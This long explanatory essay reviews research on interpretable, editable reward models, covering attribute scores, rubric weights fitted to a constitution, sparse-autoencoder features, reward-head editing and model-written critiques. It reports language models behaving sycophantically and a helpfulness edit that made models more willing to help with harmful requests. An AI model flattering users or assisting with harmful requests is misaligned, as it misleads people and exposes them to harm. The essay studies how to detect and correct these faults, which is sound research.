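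Training such a model requires labels for the attributes as well as for overall preference. Each attribute label is the answer to a question such as "Which of these two answers is more truthful?" Laguna and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 63,967 requests with four answers each. Even with only one pair of answers per request, ten attributes would give about 640,000 questions, far too many to put to people. The method therefore selects 320 questions at a time, adds the labels to the training data, retrains the model and selects again.

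It picks the questions with the highest expected information gain, that is, those whose answers should most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Many settings of the parameters fit the labels collected so far, and each gives a probability p that the first answer is, say, the more truthful. Entropy, H, measures the uncertainty in a probability. It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. The gain is

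gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

(Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative. The order here fits their stated aim of reducing uncertainty.)

Two questions can both have an average probability of 50% but differ in how much information the developer gains by asking them. For the first, every plausible setting of the parameters gives 50%, perhaps because the two answers are equally truthful. Both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the second, half of the settings give 95% and the other half 5%. The average is still 50%, but each setting on its own has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. The developer can use the answer to the second question to decide which half to discard.

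Over five runs, this rule improved the accuracy of the attribute predictions faster than choosing questions at random. A rule that combined uncertainty with each attribute's influence on the reward came second, and picking the most uncertain scores made little difference. Predicted preferences were about equally accurate under every rule. The method therefore saves labels for a developer who wants attribute scores that people can read and correct, but these results give no reason to use it only to predict preferences better.

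These results also show a saving in labels, not in people's working time, because no people did the labelling. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the attribute labels, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. For people, most of the work is reading the two answers. Someone who has read them to judge truthfulness can judge readability in a few more seconds, so a rule that jumps from pair to pair could save labels and still take more time. The savings may also depend on the language model that encodes the text. The main results used LLaMA-2 7B, which predates the dataset. With Llama 3 8B, which had probably seen the dataset in training, extra attribute labels yielded little or no improvement.

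A deeper problem is that this rule can miss errors shared by all plausible versions of the model, because it favours questions on which they disagree. If they all wrongly rate answer B as accurate, perhaps because it sounds like competent medical advice, the gain from asking about it is close to zero. Nobody is then asked, so the error will only come to light if a person notices it.

### What people do with the sliders

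In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had real people make the corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. The screen listed attributes such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each, and moving a slider immediately updated the model's diagnosis.

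Five of the twelve participants never moved a slider. The other seven made 93 changes, on about 32 of the 120 images that the group diagnosed. Only about half of the changes looked like corrections, where the participant set a score once, to a value near zero or one. The rest looked more like experiments to see how the diagnosis would respond. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The scores mostly became more accurate but the model's diagnoses mostly did not, which suggests that the attributes the doctors cared about were not the ones that drove the model's output. Participants who used the sliders reached the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

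A second study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested a move. Of the 52 who could edit the scores, 23 did. Some participants got a faulty model, trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Its suggestions were right 81% of the time, against 99% for the good model. Edits to the faulty model's scores raised or preserved the accuracy of its suggestions, while edits to the good model's scores mostly lowered it. As the games went on, people changed correct scores less often but kept changing wrong ones. Even so, the players who edited did not do significantly better overall than those who could have edited but didn't.

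The comparison suggests that people can find a wrong score when it is easy to check. Anyone can add up a hand of cards, but recognising a plaque or a false answer about antibiotics takes training. Furby and colleagues also cite a document recommender in which people's edits to attribute values improved accuracy by 20% to 47%. There, as with inferred tastes in films, the people editing had knowledge that the model lacked.

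People may also notice a wrong score and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases in which the model's prediction was right but up to two of its attribute scores were wrong. In one of two versions of the decision support, each wrong score multiplied the odds that a participant would follow the correct prediction by 0.72. If 80% would have followed it with every score right, 74% would have with one score wrong and 67% with two. In the other version, wrong scores made almost no difference. The result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and some of the labels that defined a "wrong" score were themselves unreliable. If it holds for attribute-based rewards, a visible error in a minor score could lead a rater to overturn a correct verdict.

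### Visible weights and the three-bathroom apartment

The best evidence on whether people notice a mistake comes from a simpler model and a much larger sample. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most of them had help from a model that, like an attribute-based reward, was a weighted sum. In its simplest form it was

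price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight of the apartment's features, and whether participants saw the model's weights or only the price it gave. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed. For ordinary apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price after rounding, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

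To create a mistake, the researchers looked for apartments that the unaltered model would misprice. Its weakness was the value it placed on bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. One real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for about $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented another with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,516,000. Participants saw these two last, after ten ordinary apartments, and the researchers measured success by how far participants moved away from the model's price.

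People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates much better than people who couldn't. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their own estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the weights. The table gives this difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. Negative numbers mean that people who saw the weights corrected less.

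| Experiment | People with a model | Effect of visible weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | −0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | −0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | −0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the odd layout | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effects were small, with a difference of about $37,000 on a price of $1.5 million in the first experiment. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person without the weights would have made the larger correction 55% of the time in the first experiment and 60% of the time in the fourth. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price. The direction of the effect is striking because showing people how a model works is supposed to help them catch its errors.

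Merely seeing the model's price hurt accuracy more. In the first two experiments, participants without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment better than those with one, by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Having a model clearly helped on ordinary apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who see the weights overlook the odd layout because they have too much information to take in. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's price before seeing it. Those who knew the weights guessed well, which may have fixed the inflated figure in their minds. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the effect remained, so anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain it. Half the participants in that experiment also saw a message in red saying that the combination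 of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. With this warning, people corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

The warning supports the idea that people had overlooked something, though not necessarily because they had too much information. The visible model in the fourth experiment had only two weights, and there was no strong sign in the earlier experiments that people missed more with eight features than with two. An explanation that fits about as well is that the formula directed their attention to bathrooms and floor area, and away from the number of bedrooms, which reveals the mistake but isn't in the formula. A reward breakdown could have the same effect if someone checks whether 0.5 × 6, 0.3 × 6 and 0.4 × 9 add up to 8.4 instead of whether influenza is viral.

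The parallel is not exact, because the participants were laypeople who could change only their own estimate, not the model. Every feature of the apartments was also correct. The model had no attribute for the balance of bathrooms and bedrooms, so correcting a score would not have helped. Still, the harm from visible weights disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model. A rater could take a similar, easy precaution by scoring an answer's accuracy before seeing the model's score, then looking at the cases where the two differ. Warnings would be harder to arrange. The researchers knew exactly where the mistake was when they wrote theirs, but a real system would have to detect odd cases by itself and would sometimes raise false alarms.

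### The value of an edit and the chance that someone makes it

Lowering B's accuracy score from 6 to 3 reduces its reward by 1.5 points, whoever makes the change. Experiments with stored labels measure this effect. The practical benefit of correcting scores also depends on how often people correct a wrong score and how often they change one that was right.

Most scores are right, so a reviewer who mistakenly changes even a small share of the right ones can introduce more errors than they remove. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, about 3.4% of the attribute scores were wrong, or roughly four of the 112 for each photograph. A reviewer who went through the whole list, fixed half of the wrong scores and mistakenly changed 2% of the right ones would, on average, remove 1.9 errors per photograph and introduce 2.2. Replacing the scores with stored labels would have removed all four errors and introduced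 none.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the value of corrections depends on which attributes and cases people are asked to focus on. If a program picked out ten scores for the same reviewer, three of them wrong, the reviewer would fix 1.5 errors and introduce 0.14 on average, with no more skill than before.

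## Changing rubric weights and training on the new reward

Changing a weight can correct an answer's score, but the reward exists to train a language model, so the correction succeeds only if the trained model's behaviour changes as intended. Attributes that tend to occur together with the edited one may cancel the change, or the model may learn to exploit some behaviour that the reward leaves out. Gaebler and colleagues tested whether such corrections succeed by changing a few weights in a large rubric, training three language models on each new reward and measuring how their answers changed.

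### From a constitution to 329 rubric items

The rubric is based on Claude's constitution, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7, a version of that model, divided the document into sections and turned the behaviours in each into rubric items. Every item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. One item covers attempts to argue the model into crossing a strict limit. An answer scores 0 if the model holds firm or nobody made such an argument, 1 if the model wavers with a phrase like "just this once", and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

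A weight has a clear meaning only if its item measures one behaviour in one direction. An early item on political balance did not distinguish answers that argued both sides from those that argued neither. The researchers replaced it with two items, one for how fully an answer develops liberal arguments and one for conservative arguments. They also used separate items for feedback that is too harsh and too soft. They left out deliberate underperformance because a single answer isn't enough to judge how well the model could have done. To find unclear items, they had a smaller model grade the same answers repeatedly, and AI agents rewrote the items it scored inconsistently.

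The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful, but the experiments used only 89. The researchers kept items whose scores had an entropy of at least 0.47 bits in one of the four test settings, along with every item whose weight they planned to change. A yes-or-no item that comes out "yes" 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Using all 329 items would have required 3.7 times as many grades, and items that rarely vary provide little data for setting their weights. But a trained model may show a behaviour that was rare among the answers used to choose the items, and the reward would then neither encourage nor discourage it.

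### Weights fitted to a model's own rankings

The three models, which anyone can download, were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers built a separate baseline reward for each model from deliberately varied candidate answers. Each harmful request had four answers: two existing ones, a softened version of the more harmful of the two, and a refusal. Each political question had nine, which argued the two sides with varying strength.

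The model scored each candidate on the 89 items. In a separate step, it read the whole constitution and picked the candidate that fitted it best, then the best of those that remained, until it had ranked them all. The Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings, gives the probability of each pick:

P(y picked next) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)), summing over the candidates y′ that remain

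If three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being ranked first are 67%, 24% and 9%. Once the first candidate has been ranked, the second beats the third 73% of the time, as under Bradley-Terry. Gaebler and colleagues chose the weights that made each model's roughly 800 rankings most probable.

The baseline therefore reflects how each model applied the constitution, not what people prefer. As a check, the researchers compared its rankings of answers to harmful requests with those of five established reward models. The rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the five about as closely as the five agreed with one another. The correlations for GPT-OSS were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower in the other three settings. The comparison therefore does little to support the GPT-OSS baseline, although low agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since established reward models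 can be biased too.

### How a new weight changes a model

After an edit, a program recalculates every candidate's reward and selects the winner for each of the 1,000 training prompts per task. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the winners, training it further to reproduce them. They keep the prompts, candidates and training procedure the same for every setting of the weights, so only the selected answers differ.

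An edit therefore affects training only when it changes the winning answer. In the influenza example, cutting the weight on agreement from 0.4 to 0.3 would leave answer B ahead by 7.5 to 6.7, and the model would train on the same answer as before. Cutting it to 0.1 would make A the winner. The researchers also tested infinite weights, where the edited items determine the winner and the rest of the reward only breaks ties.

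This procedure applies less training pressure than reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing new answers and can drift towards whatever the reward overvalues. Here, only answers in the prepared set could be chosen. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold under stronger pressure.

### Political lean, and help with harmful requests

One type of edit raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount, or did the reverse. The researchers trained the models on questions from 18 political topics and excluded seven others, including abortion, guns and climate. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better.

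All three models moved in the intended direction, on the excluded topics as well as the trained ones. The settings covered a range of political lean about as wide as that of existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range. The paper shows the size of these shifts in charts but doesn't give numbers. Because the excluded topics shifted too, anyone correcting a political tilt doesn't need training questions on every topic where it appears.

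A second edit raised the weights on four items about helpfulness, such as engaging with the user's final goals, and left every weight on harm unchanged. The models became more helpful and more harmful, including on categories of harmful request excluded from training, such as psychological manipulation.

The added harm was hard to avoid in this test. The test used only requests for which people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be less safe, and it scored a usable answer to a dangerous request as fully helpful. The result shows that a developer can choose a point on this trade-off between helpfulness and safety. It doesn't show whether the same edit would stop a model from refusing harmless requests, an error developers would more often want to correct.

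The researchers varied both edits together to look for side effects. Harmfulness stayed fairly stable when they changed political lean. Raising helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially versions of Gemma with a strong conservative weighting. This may be more than a technical flaw, since political views and views about harm overlap.

General ability, measured by tests of knowledge and instruction following, changed little between weight settings. But the fine-tuned Qwen and GPT-OSS models generally scored below the original models on instruction following regardless of the weights, so some of the loss probably came from the fine-tuning itself. Each test had 200 questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about six points, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

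### Removing a reward for sycophancy

Repairing sycophancy is closer to correcting an error, because the constitution makes clear which direction is wrong. In the sycophancy test, a user asks for feedback on a text and a rating out of five, saying in one version that they like the text and in another that they dislike it. The researchers call the difference between the average ratings in the two versions the framing gap. It is zero if the user's opinion doesn't change the average rating.

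The researchers found the error by reading the fitted weights. In Gemma's baseline reward, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal answers received a higher reward. Gemma had produced the rankings used to fit this weight while following a constitution that discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An opaque reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference, but the researchers could not have found it by reading a single number.

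When the grader compares an answer with a fresh one written without the user's opinion, it records how far the substance has moved, from 0 to 4, and in which direction. Movement towards what the user wants to hear counts as sycophancy. Movement away from it counts under a separate item, "performative independence". The repair penalised both:

new reward = old reward − β × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence)

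Here β is the penalty strength, and σ is the standard deviation of the old reward across the candidates. Without the second item, an answer could avoid the penalty by disagreeing with the user for the sake of it.

Suppose a user says they love a poem, and a fresh answer generated without this information rates the poem 3. One candidate rates it 5 and gets a sycophancy score of 3, while another rates it 3 and gets a sycophancy score of 0. If the old reward is 0.9σ higher for the first candidate, a penalty with β = 0.5 subtracts 1.5σ from that candidate's reward, which puts the second candidate ahead by 0.6σ.

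As the penalty grew, the framing gap fell substantially in all three models. It fell on new poems and mathematical solutions, the types of text used in training, and also on arguments, which training had excluded. Under the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models tested for comparison, though it did not disappear.

Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to imprecise grading. If the grader underestimates how sycophantic an answer is, that answer can be selected even with an infinite penalty on sycophancy, so increasing the weight can't solve the problem. They suggest grading each answer several times and averaging the scores, which would reduce random errors but not consistent ones.

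The gap also fell in Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose rewards had not clearly favoured sycophancy. Some of their sensitivity to users' opinions must therefore have had another source, such as items that tend to accompany sycophancy or habits from earlier training. So setting Gemma's faulty weight to zero might not have been enough, and the penalty went further.

A smaller framing gap doesn't prove that the ratings are more accurate, since a model that gave every text a 3 would have no gap. For the mathematical solutions, comparing the ratings with the correctness of the work would help show whether accuracy improved.

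To prevent such errors in advance, the researchers also refitted the rewards with a rule that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable behaviours can't have positive ones, except for the two items on political arguments. Adding the sycophancy penalty to these rewards gave similar results. The rule removes the need to notice weights with the wrong sign, but someone still has to decide which behaviours are undesirable, and a weight with the right sign can still be far too large or too small.

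### Leaving an attribute out

A weight edit can correct a bias only if the rubric has an item that captures it. In another experiment, the rubric protected against bias because of what it could not represent. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a name such as Ashley or Michael. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other.

Gaebler and colleagues imitated biased raters by switching a model's preference, with probability q, wherever it had preferred the job that went against the gender stereotype. Between 52% and 58% of the preferences matched the stereotype before any switching, and all of them did when q was 1. They fitted both ordinary reward models and rubric rewards to the altered preferences, then fine-tuned language models on the answers each reward selected.

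With ordinary reward models, more bias in the preferences led to substantially more stereotyped job recommendations. It also affected film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With rubric rewards, the recommendations changed little, whether or not the researchers restricted the signs of the weights.

No one edited the weights to get this result. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but it doesn't record which group benefits, so no weight on that item can reward recommending one job to women and the other to men. The bias could still enter through other items that correlate with stereotyped answers, but this had little effect in this task.

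The comparison probably favours the rubric somewhat, because the researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models solely on 400 job preferences, whereas only about a quarter of the rankings behind the rubric reward came from the job task. The other rankings were unaltered and may have diluted the bias. Restricting the attributes also blocks useful information as readily as bias. For example, a reward based on a rubric with no item for accuracy could not capture people's preference for accurate answers.

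### Changing one feature among thousands

Writing and scoring a rubric takes a lot of work, so other researchers look for editable attributes inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* presents SARM, which is built on Meta's Llama 3 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the set has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. The reward is again a weighted sum, but of feature strengths instead of attribute scores.

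Changing a feature's weight has no effect on answers in which that feature is inactive. Changing a rubric item's weight likewise has no effect on answers that score 0 on that item. But nearly all features are inactive for any given answer, so changing one feature's weight should affect fewer answers than changing one rubric item's weight.

To test this, the researchers had a program pick the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset, then multiplied its weight by a constant. On another dataset, rewards rose clearly for the preferred answers to safety-related requests and stayed largely the same for all other answers, including the rejected answers to the same requests. The edit was therefore well targeted, but the higher rewards didn't necessarily correct mistakes, because many of the preferred answers may already have outscored the rejected ones. The largest SARM model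 ranked the preferred answer first on 91.3% of safety cases before any edit.

The design did not reduce overall accuracy. That model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while the best of the 2025 models in the comparison scored 72.5. It did worse on factual questions, scoring 68.5 to GPT-4.1's 82.9.

Unlike rubric items, these features have no names, so GPT-4o described each one after reading passages that activated it. Some of its descriptions are doubtful. One feature that it linked to ethical considerations also activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Someone who raised the weight on this feature to encourage ethical answers might also reward a stock closing line.

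### Letting a program choose the edits

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the decisions to a program. The method takes an ordinary, already trained reward model and changes only its reward head, w. The model's reward is w · h plus a constant, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w is the list of weights on those numbers.

The researchers first named seven attributes that can mislead a reward model: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each one, the program estimates a direction C along which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then reduces the influence of that direction on the reward:

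new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

If w = (3, 1) and C = (1, 1), moving an answer one step along C originally adds 4 points to its reward. With λ at 0.5, the new w is (2, 0) and the same step adds 2 points. With λ at 1, w is (1, −1) and the step adds nothing. With λ at 1.5, w is (0, −2) and the step subtracts 2 points, so the edited reward penalizes the attribute it originally rewarded.

For each attribute, the program chooses the λ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy by more than two points on 13,172 ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly rewards vary with them and how much each edit would change the rewards, then combines up to four edits. It does this without data on which answers people preferred in the new dataset.

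The table gives average accuracy across five reward models. For comparison, it includes a method that retrains the reward model on additional preference pairs built to counter such biases.

| Test | Original | Retrained | Edited by BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

All five models improved on all three tests, although some reported scores within RM-Bench-Hard fell slightly. One model fell from 66.8% to 65.9% on mathematics, and another from 93.7% to 93.4% on safety.

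These tests are much better at revealing benefits than side effects. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. For one model, the program set λ for length to 1.5 on this test, which penalises length instead of ignoring it. The same edit could do harm where people prefer a longer answer for good reason. The two-point limit gives some protection but still allows a net loss of about 260 correct judgments on the ordinary pairs.

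Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward for reinforcement learning, which Gaebler and colleagues did not try. They trained two small language models on the original and edited rewards and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge 100 answers from each. With the edited reward, needlessly long answers fell from 74 to 58 for one model and from 70 to 55 for the other. Sycophantic answers fell from 8 to 4 and from 11 to 3, but these counts are too low for a precise estimate. Judged quality rose slightly for the first model and stayed the same for the second.

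An edit that seems obvious can be wrong for a particular model. When Liu and colleagues applied the sycophancy edit to every dataset, it improved one reward model by 3.1 to 11.5 points but made another slightly worse on all three tests. The program avoided this mistake by checking which attributes affected the rewards, though it could choose only from the researchers' list of seven.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) does without such a list. It proposes a behaviour that may explain why one answer earned more than another, then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one to see whether the rewards move as expected. Depending on the models involved, 38% to 48% of proposals passed both checks. A proposal that fails may still look plausible, so developers should test proposals this way before editing anything. To correct the biases, *RewardExplainer*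 adds the unwanted behaviour to rejected answers and retrains the reward model on the results, rather than changing attribute weights.

### What the edits cost and who chose them

| Method | Who chose the edit | Work needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric weights (Gaebler and colleagues) | The researchers chose the items and tested a range of weights | Writing and checking 329 items, creating candidate answers, scoring and ranking them |
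| One feature's weight (SARM) | The researchers chose safety and the multiplier, and a program chose the feature | Training the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of text, training the reward model, describing the features |
| Reward head (BiasReducer) | The researchers listed seven attributes, and a program chose among them and set the strength | Training an encoder on 53,678 preference pairs and on answers rewritten to show more or less of most attributes |

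Once this work is complete, changing a weight takes almost no effort, but the preparation takes a lot because it has to cover every answer. In the rubric experiments, Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades, 89 for each of some 26,400 candidate answers. The researchers could reuse those grades for every new set of weights, but each set still required another round of fine-tuning, and they released 445 fine-tuned versions of the models. SARM and BiasReducer avoid most of the grading. Their edits change a reward model's scores immediately, but a language model already trained on the old reward will not change until it is trained on the new one.

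None of these three studies tested whether ordinary raters would choose the same edits. Someone reading Gemma's 89 weights might well notice the positive weight on sycophancy, because the sign is clearly wrong for an item with that name. The helpfulness edit would be harder to judge. One of the four items it raised is called "brilliant-friend engagement", and a rater couldn't tell from that name that a higher weight could make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

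## Using and editing model-written critiques of summaries

A written critique avoids the problem of unclear attribute names because it describes a particular fault in a particular answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested at OpenAI whether such critiques help people find faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) later followed the same approach for computer code.

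The models are older than ChatGPT and long out of date, and they learned to write critiques only by imitating people. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics trained with reinforcement learning usually do better than those trained by imitation. The 2022 results are therefore a better guide to how people use critiques than to how good model-written critiques are now.

In this experiment, the rater judged the summary and the model only made suggestions. Editing a suggestion changed the rater's own list of faults, but no judge model read the edited text and reconsidered its verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether reading a critique helps a person notice a mistake, which is an earlier step in correcting a generative reward model.

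### Copying a critique and changing it

The summaries answered questions about a single topic in a longer text, such as what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. The texts were stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on several tasks, including writing summaries, predicting whether a summary has any flaw, writing critiques, and predicting whether a person would find a given critique valid and helpful. A critique's helpfulness score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" on the last of these tasks.

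The model wrote eight critiques of each summary, each at a different randomness setting. A program removed duplicates and showed the rest to the rater in order of predicted helpfulness, along with their scores. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it, or write critiques from scratch. They marked how severe each fault was and rated the whole summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

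The published samples include several edits. According to one summary, Yafa was afraid soldiers would take her candy, and the model's critique was only "The answer is incorrect." The rater kept this and added that soldiers had taken Yafa's father away before she could give him his gloves. Another critique listed two omissions from a summary, an old man's name and the fact that he was a con artist. The rater kept the first point and replaced the second with a detail about a woman who had broken off contact with him.

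Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. They may have found most of the critiques good enough, or they may have accepted them without much checking, which would be over-reliance.

### More faults in the same time

Saunders and colleagues used three kinds of summary: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters assessed each kind with and without the model's critiques, for six conditions in total. A different rater took each condition, and none had seen the text before. Otherwise, a rater who had just read the honest summary could have spotted the deliberate flaw by comparing the two.

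Raters assisted by the model found about 50% more faults than unassisted raters. They copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters wrote in total. If an unassisted rater found two faults, an assisted rater would list about three, two copied from the model and one written from scratch. The model's suggestions partly replaced the raters' own searching, so the number of copied critiques overstates how much the assistance added.

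The time per summary barely changed. In an earlier test, raters without help found an average of 0.74 faults per summary in 6.3 minutes. With four critiques they found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, though the half-minute difference is within the margin of error. With eight they found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes. The second four critiques increased the number of faults found slightly less than the first four did.

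Raters also became harsher with help. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

### Planted flaws

A lower rating is more accurate only if the extra faults are real and important. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, so raters always had complaints to choose from. The largest increases were in minor faults and in complaints about missing information. Complaints about missing information are easy to make because every summary leaves something out. For example, one rater copied the suggestion that an honest summary about earthquake prediction should mention a particular failed experiment. Raters also reported more major and critical faults, but they assigned these severity labels themselves.

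Harsher ratings alone don't improve a reward model, because subtracting 0.7 points from every summary's rating would leave every comparison unchanged. Critiques improve the comparisons only if they lower the ratings of bad summaries more than those of good ones.

The deliberately misleading summaries provide a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. The writers recorded the intended criticism, usually a single point, and later checked whether each rater had found it. They also judged whether the rater's other criticisms were valid.

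| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The gain of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one sample, a summary of the character of Andrew Birkin included the false detail that he had moved into a silver bus. The unassisted rater wrote that the summary "misconstrues certain details of the text" and gave it 5. The assisted rater copied a critique pointing out that the text never mentions such a move, and gave the summary 3.

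The nearly constant share of valid critiques suggests that raters did not simply accept everything on the screen. But they listed more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. A reward model trained on these lists would be trained on false complaints as well as true ones. Even with eight critiques to read, raters missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

Flaws that people plant may differ from those that models produce by accident. A former member of the OpenAI team, in the commentary *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, calls the planted flaws the experiment's cleanest test and expects similar results for natural errors, which are much harder to count. Researchers still test with planted flaws. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers and measures whether language models find them.

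### The comparison test that came first

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers rather than from lists of faults in a single answer. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help raters compare answers but gave up, and they describe the attempt briefly in an appendix.

Critiques made raters faster at comparing answers, but their effect on accuracy was harder to measure because nobody knew for certain which answer was better. The researchers planned to treat the pooled judgments of five unassisted people as the correct choice and test whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers dropped the task because it took far more effort and labelling than fault-finding to show any effect.

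A rough calculation shows why. Two raters in this project agreed on about 75% of comparisons. Suppose a single rater also matches the pooled judgment 75% of the time without help, and 78% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,100 comparisons in each condition, plus five reference judgments for every pair. They would need only about 110 summaries in each condition to detect a rise from 27% to 45%, as with the planted flaws.

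The pooled judgment is also least reliable on subtle flaws, where raters most need help. If five unassisted people each have an independent 27% chance of noticing such a flaw, the chance that at least three notice it is only 13%. An assisted rater who correctly marked an answer down for that flaw could then be counted as wrong because the majority missed it.

The result with human-written critiques shows that good critiques can help with comparisons, so the failed attempt doesn't show that model-written ones are useless for this. But the well-known figures from this experiment are about finding flaws, and a newly found flaw often leaves a comparison unchanged. In the influenza example, a rater who learns that answer B recommends a useless drug should switch to A, but learning that B also has a clumsy opening sentence, though a valid criticism, is no reason to change the verdict.

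### Detecting a flaw without describing it

A critique can help only with the flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether their model could detect flaws that its critiques left out. They had trained the same model to predict whether a summary was flawed and to write critiques, so they could compare the two abilities directly.

For each topic, the model wrote two summaries. One method kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed. The other method used a critique of each summary. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the fault was, and the method kept the summary with the less serious fault. The researchers then compared the quality of the summaries each method selected.

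Selecting summaries by the model's own predictions gave better results than selecting them using its critiques. This gap stayed about the same from the smallest of five models to the largest, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Showing a person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved the selection, but the results still seemed worse than those from the predictions.

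The gap between critiques and predictions depends on the task. The critiques did better when the model added two six-digit numbers or answered reading-comprehension questions. One likely reason is that a program with access to the right answers checked the critiques on these tasks, while nothing checked the model's prediction that an answer was wrong.

Another test paired an honest summary with a misleading one, which is close to what a reward model has to judge. The predictions identified the honest summary more often than the critiques did, however many critiques the model wrote. No person read the critiques in this test, which instead used their helpfulness scores. Those scores may have favoured trivial but valid complaints over serious ones.

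The model could correctly predict that a summary has a flaw without identifying a specific one. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognise an individual writer's style and have learned that this writer makes more mistakes. It would then have no particular flaw to describe in a critique, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model identified a flaw and failed to report it.

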